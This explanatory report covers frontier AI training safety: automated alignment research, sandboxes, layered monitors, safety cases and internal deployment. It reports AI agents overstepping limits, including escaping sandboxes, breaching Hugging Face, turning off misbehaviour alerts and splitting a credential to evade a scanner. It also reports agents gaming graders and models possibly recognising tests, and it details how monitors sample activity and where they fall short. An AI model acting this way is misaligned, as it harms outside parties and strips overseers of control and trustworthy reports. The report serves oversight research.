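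### Using AI to find better training methods

AI agents can also search for training methods that correct bad behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to reduce in small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and used the score to plan the next attempt.

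The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method had closed. If a model behaved honestly in 40 percent of cases and a method raised this to 70 percent, it had closed half the gap. The researchers combined several tests with a geometric mean, which favours balanced improvement. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on one test and 20 percent on another scores 40 percent, and a method that makes no improvement on even one test scores zero. They rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

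| Problem | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
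| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |

On all ten problems, the best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. They worked on models up to 4.7 times as large too, so the agents are unlikely to have merely learned to pass particular tests.

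For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents could learn from each result, whereas the people had to submit their ideas untested. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison.

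The agents sometimes cheated too. The researchers detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but some tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from detected cheating. The researchers add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder might be caught less often.

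In a trial closer to real development, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 percent of the gap in an automated audit of the ten problems. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. However, the weaker model had been optimising for this audit, which covered only those ten problems. The study did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

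The method also works only if someone has noticed a problem and built a test for it. It doesn't help with rare or unknown failures, and it will be slower for problems that appear only after an agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues worry that capabilities may improve faster than alignment because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

### What later barriers still have to do

Filtering training data can reduce a company's dependence on later safeguards when the danger is specialised knowledge. The effect remains in the model's weights even if they are stolen. Better tasks and rewards may lead agents to try to break rules less often, which would leave fewer attempts for containment and monitoring to stop.

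Neither method can guarantee how a model will behave in situations its developer did not foresee. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accepts that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. The company depends most heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when a model may already be highly capable but its alignment is least certain.

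## Isolating and monitoring models during training

Each update to a model's weights during reinforcement learning can change its behaviour, so last week's test results are for a slightly different model. Developers therefore need precautions that work even if the model misbehaves, which means limiting what it can access and quickly detecting when it gets past those limits.

OpenAI organises its protections in four layers:

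- **Alignment** makes the model less likely to attempt something harmful.
- **Sandboxing** confines the model to an isolated environment.
- **Blocking safeguards** stop particular actions, for example through an automatic reviewer that can refuse a risky command.
- **Monitoring** detects unsafe behaviour so that people or software can step in.

All four measures apply throughout a model's life, but their relative importance changes. Sandboxing matters most in training, when a model can do its work in a closed environment. Once the model is in use, employees and customers want it to reach their files and the internet, so the company has to rely more on alignment and on blocking individual actions. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

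### Separated machines and networks

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a model's commands run. OpenAI adds a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the work from the physical machine, and a barrier around the cluster that cuts it off from the internet. The company believes frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. A model that is learning to search can use a stored copy of the web instead, but the copy goes out of date and doesn't let the model practise everything it will later do on live websites.

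After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also changed the network behind the sandboxes. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced accounts' permanent permissions. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the aim is that compromising one program should not be enough to give an agent access to the internet or to other internal networks.

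OpenAI continuously tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models attack them. Its reinforcement learning guidelines, introduced in September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, recommend using saved copies of the model in training as attackers, after a safety analysis. The attackers then have roughly the same abilities as the model that the barrier must contain. According to The Indian Express, developers should also attack every service that a model can access, including the stored copy of the web. These tests are good at finding flaws but cannot show that none remain, and a model that deliberately held back would make the barrier look stronger than it is.

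The guidelines also call for tamper-proof records of what agents do. Developers can keep the transcripts in write-once storage, which accepts new entries but prevents changes to old ones. This protects the records from accidental edits by staff and from agents that try to hide what they did. An entry may still be false when it is first recorded, so investigators need a second source, such as network logs, to check it against.

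### What the monitors cover and cost

Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal coding agents and the largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. In August it began requiring monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Its more capable Astra models must be monitored whenever they use tools.

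The company published a fuller description on 29 October. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the system uses little computing power on most activity and more on whatever looks suspicious:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. They are set to catch as much as possible, at the price of many false alarms.
2. Another model reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use.
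3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case from the full history and can run code in a sandbox of its own.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI does not yet know how well the first stage detects unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the second stage a random 5 percent of the activity that the classifiers did not flag. If the classifiers always missed a certain trick, a single use of it would have a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the second stage. After 59 uses, the chance that at least one had reached it would be about 95 percent. Random checks can therefore reveal misbehaviour that a model repeats often, but they would probably miss a rare, serious act.

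OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its system detects something worrying. If an important security boundary appears to have been crossed, the safety, security and research teams all receive a page. They then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should otherwise pause the work. This rule is usefully strict because they are expected to stop even if they are still unsure. But if both steps take the full 30 minutes, an agent can continue for an hour after the system first detects the problem.

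OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as running it, though this varies a lot between tasks. If 10,000 chips were running agents through their training tasks, monitoring the agents would take the equivalent of about 2,000 more. Monitoring would add a smaller percentage to a whole training run, which also uses computing to adjust the model's weights. The estimate excludes engineers' time and research delays, which OpenAI describes as costly but does not quantify.

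### How much protection several layers give

Developers use several layers of protection because they expect each one to fail sometimes. If a sandbox, a blocking safeguard and a monitor each fail in 1 of every 100 dangerous attempts, and the failures are independent, all three fail together in 1 of every million attempts (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

If a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that disables all three layers at once, all three fail together from that cause in 1 of every 1,000 attempts. The remaining failures coincide by chance only about 0.7 times per million attempts, which hardly changes the total. The combined failure rate is therefore about a thousand times higher than in the first calculation, although each layer is as reliable as before.

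A fourth layer would barely help if the shared cause disabled it as well. Halving the proportion of failures that have a shared cause would halve the total risk, to about 1 in 2,000. Adding similar layers therefore helps developers less than making sure their layers fail for different reasons. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real failure rates for these safeguards.

Common causes of failure are easy to find in AI development. Two barriers may depend on the same internal service, or a manager may switch off several safeguards for the same test. The agent can also be a common cause if it can both leave its sandbox and interfere with the alarm. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened or turned off alerts in a system meant to flag misbehaviour. In *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, Ghaffary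 (2026) reports that the company did not yet have a satisfying explanation and was examining whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

### The incidents of 2026

During cybersecurity evaluations in July, OpenAI relied on a sandbox that it had tested and believed to be secure. It had not turned on its monitors for these evaluations, and the agents lacked the protections that customers' agents have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately set up a message board, shared discoveries and reached the internet. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

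A layer that is switched off fails every time. In the example above, the chance of complete failure with only the sandbox in place would be 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times higher than with three independent layers.

OpenAI had time to intervene. The agents first messaged each other on 12 May, and later that month an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. After an outage in early July, engineers repaired the affected service and restarted the evaluations. The managers handling the outage did not know how extensively the agents had been communicating. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, but OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July.

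Afterwards OpenAI locked away the weights of the research model mainly responsible, extended its monitoring and clarified who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. It also replayed the recorded activity through its new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent check of this result. During its investigation, OpenAI had also used hindsight to make a monitor better at recognising this type of behaviour. If the monitors in the replay benefited from that work, the test is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar attack.

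That summer, Anthropic revealed that Claude had escaped a test and breached three companies, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anthropic had also relied on a test environment that failed to contain the model. The company later paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning.

By 20 September, OpenAI had strengthened its barriers and was monitoring its training runs. Its safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. The first assumption proved wrong during a search task, when an agent got past the network restrictions and sent at least 18 questions to a public chatbot, including some about further ways to reach the web. No damage to anyone outside the company has been reported. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*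 (Kahn, 2026) concludes that the improvements made after July were insufficient.

The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically, as it was meant to, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). That is about five times the half hour OpenAI allows for its most serious alerts.

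OpenAI added two independent blocks and paused work on its most capable models. It also abandoned training this model, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised what the agent did. A penalty makes a behaviour less likely in future, but it doesn't undo an attempt that has already happened.

In November OpenAI described a central system for stopping research work. *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between a decision to intervene and the end of the model's output, which also stops if the control system itself goes down. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that the stop is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research project having a working off switch. This removes one of September's two delays. Reducing the other, people's hesitation over whether to stop, depends on clear rules and on staff willing to interrupt an expensive run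 for what may be a false alarm. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully automatic.

### Configuration errors or a new kind of hazard

These incidents have much in common with other computer failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Staff had left monitors off, and one team's observations did not reach the people who needed them. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had also deliberately loosened settings before an incident there. They gave agents live internet access, turned off the filters against cyberattacks, and recorded 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI says two of these events involved one of its models. The rest involved one or more models from another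 developer.

The settings may explain some of the agents' behaviour. When OpenAI later ran similar cybersecurity tasks with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. On this reading, companies mostly need to apply their existing safeguards everywhere.

OpenAI itself does not regard July as merely a lapse in security. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports its conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security had, and the company calls the incident a "warning shot". Its account contains several details that are hard to explain by configuration alone:

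- Agents regained internet access by 8 July, around the time engineers finished rebuilding the service they had exploited.
- Some noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. One held back for that reason, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go.
- Many already had the answer they needed. They carried on for days because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

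Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, so the agents did not all share a hostile aim. The pressure came largely from the tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents would have had less reason to look elsewhere for a solution if they could have reported a task as impossible and stopped, which OpenAI now rewards its models for doing.

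In a later experiment, OpenAI gave two models the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and planted decoys that a cheating agent might attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Since the environment was the same, the difference must come from the models themselves. Better training can therefore prevent some attacks even where the configuration allows them, at least in conditions like the test's.

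The mistakes were ordinary, but conventional software could have run for years on systems with the same flaws without exploiting them. Agents under pressure to finish a task searched for the flaws and shared what they found. A rate of configuration errors that was tolerable in an ordinary data centre may be too high for one that trains capable agents.

### Models that are harder to monitor

Monitors work best when a model writes down what it is about to do. If an agent states in its reasoning that it will cheat, a monitor can raise the alarm before the agent acts. Otherwise, the monitor has to infer the intention from the agent's actions or internal activity. OpenAI measures this property, called monitorability, during training and again before release.

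OpenAI finds its newer, more capable models harder to monitor, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the company says that it takes this trend seriously and that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

After reports that Astra uses a more efficient architecture, some outside experts worried that the design might cause more of its reasoning to take place where nobody can read it. Pachocki replied that monitoring could become more difficult, but for reasons that do not depend on the architecture, and that the company can do things to strengthen monitoring (Fortune, 2026). If he is right about the cause, returning to older designs would not solve the problem.

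Lower monitorability also makes the good results from the decoy tests harder to interpret. Astra's perfect score may well mean it is better aligned than its predecessor, but a model that had recognised the decoys would get the same score. A developer has more difficulty telling these explanations apart when less of the model's reasoning is readable.

OpenAI's stated goal is for future models to behave so well that the monitors never have to intervene, and it does not expect monitoring to make up for poor alignment. Until then, if monitors can no longer rely on a model's written reasoning, developers will more often learn of an attack only after it has begun, which makes the barriers around the model and the speed of the shutdown more important.

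## Safety cases and how far they can show that a model is safe

A developer with a sandbox, blocking safeguards and monitors still has to decide whether they are good enough together for a particular training run. In a safety case, the developer gives its reasons for thinking they are, with evidence for each, and other people look for faults in the argument. The developer goes ahead with the run only if the argument holds up.

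A safety case reverses the usual burden of proof. The company has to show that its model is safe enough, so poor tests count against it, and someone who suspects a danger does not have to prove it first. If a company instead tests a nearly finished model and proceeds unless it finds a dangerous ability, it benefits from poor tests because they find nothing.

### From reactors to AI models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Regulations from 1992 require offshore energy companies to produce them, and safety cases have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects each claim to the arguments and evidence for it.

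Regulators who use safety cases generally set a goal and let the company argue how it will meet that goal. Engineers start writing the safety case when they draw up the first designs and update it until they retire the system. In Britain, they must make each risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they may stop only when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

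Researchers proposed the same approach for AI in 2024. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Clymer and colleagues focused on the decision to deploy, and on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute then drafted templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks and another for arguing that safeguards would contain a model even if it tried to do harm.

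Developers took up the idea in their safety frameworks. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, Anthropic's framework called for an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

### An example for one training run

In an invented example, a developer plans to spend six weeks using reinforcement learning to teach a model to program. The top claim of its safety case is that no agent will cause serious harm outside the training cluster during those six weeks. The claim doesn't cover theft of the weights or what the finished model might do for customers. Three sub-claims support it.

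| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Known objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward attempts to break out | Reviewers checked 300 randomly chosen tasks and found none that an agent could win by attacking another computer | Nobody adds unreviewed types of task during the run | An agent may find tricks that reviewers overlook |
| An agent that tries to break out cannot reach the internet | A saved copy of the model attacked the sandbox for two weeks and failed | The model does not become much better at hacking than the copy | The copy may have held back |
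| Staff will stop an agent that does get out before it causes serious harm | Monitors flagged 97 of 100 staged escapes, and staff then stopped the agent within ten minutes | The monitors stay on and someone is always on duty | Staff were expecting the drills |

A safety case needs an argument that connects its evidence to its claim. Even if a sample of 300 tasks contains no faulty ones, nearly 1 percent of all tasks could still be faulty. In a run of 100,000 tasks, almost 1,000 could therefore reward an attack, so the case depends heavily on the sandbox and the monitors.

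The developer can also turn its assumptions into rules for the run. It might test a new copy of the model every week and pause the run if that copy is much better at hacking than the copy that attacked the sandbox. When an assumption fails, staff can see which claims still hold. After an OpenAI agent reached the internet in September, for instance, the company's case for that run depended entirely on monitoring and a prompt shutdown.

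### OpenAI's requirement for training runs

That same month, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the requirement also applies to starting one. The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.

The guidelines also set out how people inside the company should challenge a case. Another employee writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run are directly responsible for the case, and OpenAI takes this into account in their performance reviews.

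Approval can also lapse. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate a case, such as a new security flaw, the company should immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, it should notify any affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings once the investigation ends.

The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. They also leave out pretraining, so a developer could follow them in full without making a case that its first saved weights are secure.

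OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely and that companies are improvising.

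Mowshowitz thinks that fully implementing the guidelines would put developers far ahead of where they were, but would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. Like Collman and colleagues, he worries about relying on a list of known risks. He would also count any attempt by a model to get around its safeguards as an incident, even if the safeguards stop it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. This would give developers much more data, since blocked attempts should be far more common than successful ones.

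By November, OpenAI was using safety cases in its daily work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which agents generate output must be linked to an approved case. Each job also has an identification number, which OpenAI's central shutdown system checks whenever the job requests output from a model. If a case turned out to be wrong, staff could in principle use these links to find and stop every job that depended on it.

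On 18 November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It said these requirements slow its releases but give it greater confidence to proceed. Slower releases are a real disadvantage for the company, but its confidence is not evidence that outsiders can weigh. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations have begun assessments intended to complement the safety cases.

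### How many clean trials a small risk requires

A developer who relies mainly on testing rather than argument can only put an upper limit on the model's failure rate, and that limit depends on the number of trials. If the model fails in a proportion *p* of trials, the probability that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This probability falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, but cannot claim a smaller upper limit at that confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

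If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, evaluators can conclude with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials are not enough to establish that.

Under the illustrative target of one global catastrophe in a million years, each training run could carry a risk of at most 5 in 100 million. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take 3 ÷ 0.00000005, or 60 million trials without a failure. If each trial took an hour and the company ran 10,000 at a time, testing would take 250 days. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 95 million trials.

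Even these numbers are too low if a trial is one task, because the target applies to a whole training run. If a run contained a million tasks, and each gave an agent one opportunity to cause a catastrophe, the failure rate per task would have to be below 1 in 20 trillion, and the tester would need 60 trillion trials without a failure.

The trials must also be independent. A company that ran 1,000 scenarios 60,000 times each would have 60 million results but would know little about how the model behaves in any other situation. Even if it had drawn the 1,000 scenarios at random from everything the model will encounter, seeing no failures would support only the claim that fewer than about 0.3 percent of situations lead to failure.

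An AI developer could instead test its sub-claims separately, as aircraft manufacturers do with parts. The tasks, the sandbox and the monitors would each need about 300 trials without a failure to support a failure rate of 1 in 100. Even if their failures were independent, the combined rate would be 1 in a million, which is still 20 times the target.

### Tests that a model can recognise

The rule of three works only if the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100 real opportunities, but recognises 95 percent of tests and behaves well in those. Testers would measure a failure rate of 1 in 2,000. More trials would make them more certain of this figure, which would still be 20 times too low. If the model recognised every test, testers would learn nothing from 60 million clean trials about how it behaves the rest of the time.

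This makes apparent improvements hard to interpret. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In that work, deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it acts, reduced the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend) from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. But as with Astra's perfect score on the decoys, the model may only have become better at recognising the tests. Developers can count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test, but this gives only a minimum, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

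Tests can also mislead when the model does not detect that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During internal use, it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. Told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging platform, the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then published them on the public site GitHub, as the instructions for its task suggested. Earlier models had given up on that step. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

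A short test is unlikely to reveal what a model does after an hour of failed attempts, and a monitor that checks one action at a time may not flag an action that contains only half of a credential. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity.

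OpenAI concluded that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, so a developer should combine tests with limited, monitored use and be ready to withdraw the model. This approach suits mild failures, such as an unauthorised post on GitHub, but not irreversible ones.

A safety case therefore has to include an argument that the tests resemble real use, or that the developer would notice if they did not. Apollo is assessing four claims at OpenAI that could form part of one, according to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

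- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The claims about tests and internal use depend on the claim about detection. If a model could plan subversion without leaving readable traces, finding no traces would be much weaker evidence that it had never tried.

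### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, believe that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the method. The 2024 proposals cited the use of safety cases in other industries as justification. The York researchers think this justification fails if developers leave out the techniques those industries rely on.

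Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI developers tend to write the safety argument after the model is finished. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one part of the safety argument. Most AI proposals instead argue that a model is safe because its testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start earlier, for example by considering, before they build a new architecture, whether it would make a model's reasoning harder to read.

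They also find faults in individual proposals. One template offers evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. Another would turn successful arguments into fixed standards, although engineers value safety cases for their flexibility. A third would have a separate case for pretraining, even though decisions at that stage affect every later stage.

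OpenAI's guidelines partly address the complaint about timing, because they apply while the model is still learning. But they treat reinforcement learning separately from the stages before and after it, and the York researchers oppose this kind of division. OpenAI's safety reviews between stages may compensate if the reviewers look at the model's whole history.

Feakins and colleagues sketched an example of a fuller safety case, with the top goal that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophe. It covers the danger that a model helps someone make weapons of mass destruction and the danger of deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each danger, the developer has to give evidence of controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

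The weapons example shows the reasoning step by step. A model learns dangerous facts from pretraining data that is too large to clean completely, so the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests. Because users can get around refusals, the developer adds deliberative alignment. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as more flattery of users.

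The sketch would help a developer notice gaps. For example, a company that relied on refusals alone would have little to enter under development. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove more dangerous knowledge than the sketch assumes, at least from small models. But the evidence comes from published research on different systems, so it could not justify releasing any particular model. Deceptive alignment remains the harder part to address, since a deceptive model might recognise tests meant to expose it.

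The possibility of extinction also makes risk hard to assess. Assessors usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. If they treat the severity as infinite, even a negligible probability produces an infinite risk, and no model could ever pass. Feakins and colleagues suggest relying on the British principle of making risks as low as reasonably practicable, which requires a precaution unless it is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This makes a decision possible, but with so much at stake hardly any precaution would be grossly disproportionate, so a developer that applied the principle strictly could rarely stop adding precautions.

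### The danger of paperwork

A developer could write an excellent safety case without taking more care than before. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision someone has already made. In 2008 one of them, Kelly, complained about "shelf-ware", safety cases that sit unused after approval. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing such cases is bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. A team that has to argue for safety may well stop looking once it has enough material to support its conclusion.

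David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and then described a similar problem in an essay in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blames the company's culture of sprinting from launch to launch more than any missing rule. He also wants AI companies to have backup systems against human error, as nuclear plants and busy airports do. But if he is right about the culture, a team under pressure to launch might write its safety case to fit the schedule.

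Other industries have long used safety cases, which shows that the method is workable but not how many accidents it has prevented. The engineers who know it best warn against trusting the document alone. To address this, Feakins and colleagues propose collecting evidence of risks throughout development and keeping a log of hazards, with someone responsible for dealing with each one. This would answer much of Greenblatt's objection, because the evidence would exist before anyone began to argue from it.

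Clymer and colleagues instead proposed reviewing each safety case alongside a "risk case" arguing that the system is too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. OpenAI's written dissents serve a similar purpose but are easier to combine with an ordinary safety case, because the dissenter only has to find weaknesses in an existing argument.

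The dissents and vetoes let OpenAI's leaders stop a run, but they also have an interest in finishing it. Outsiders could judge the process better if the company published how many cases its reviewers rejected and how often a dissent changed a plan. If reviewers approve every case, outsiders can't tell whether the cases were all good or the review was a formality.

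## Use inside the company and limits on AI building its successor

Staff who use a new model before its release tend to give it more access than customers would, because a programming agent is more useful if it can read internal documents, start experiments and change the company's code. This access also lets the agent do more damage, and some of the code it can change is used to train the next model or detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's agents were working on internal coding tasks when they weakened the company's alerts in October.

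Outsiders cannot look for faults in a model they have never heard of. Three models that Anthropic had trained but not released by early November finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Precautions for internal use

A risk assessment for internal use focuses less than one for release on whether strangers can get dangerous instructions from the model, and more on whether an agent could sabotage research or copy its own weights. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes an assessment of this kind, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. METR divided the danger into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they would get the chance). The companies could decide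 which confidential evidence METR published, but had no editorial control.

Better training can reduce the motive. The means grow with the model's abilities, so a developer can hardly reduce them without making the model less useful, but it can limit the opportunity by widening access in steps. A small team might first use the model on copies of the company's code, with a person approving every change. If the monitors found nothing worrying, more employees could use it on real code, but not on the training systems or the monitors.

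Such steps should be reversible. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had withdrawn its long-running model from staff after the model got around its sandbox. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Withdrawing or delaying a model leaves researchers without their best tool for a while. The company has to keep monitoring the model's tool use at every step.

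Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which cover models that only its staff use. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of these reports at first but came to value them because the company disclosed some alarming facts it could have withheld. He doubts that a law could force the same candour from a reluctant company. In his commentary on Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with Californian law and keeps another as its own policy.

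Outside reviewers have found weaknesses even in these voluntary reports. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

The public version of the August report said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers of the public version could easily have assumed the figure was well below two.

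METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### How much of the research AI already does

Recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei's account of the two extremes. At one extreme, companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, which Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, models would build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may be capable of this soon and that no company should do it.

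In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led each part of it. Anthropic's earlier *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. That is weaker evidence, since more code does not necessarily mean more progress.

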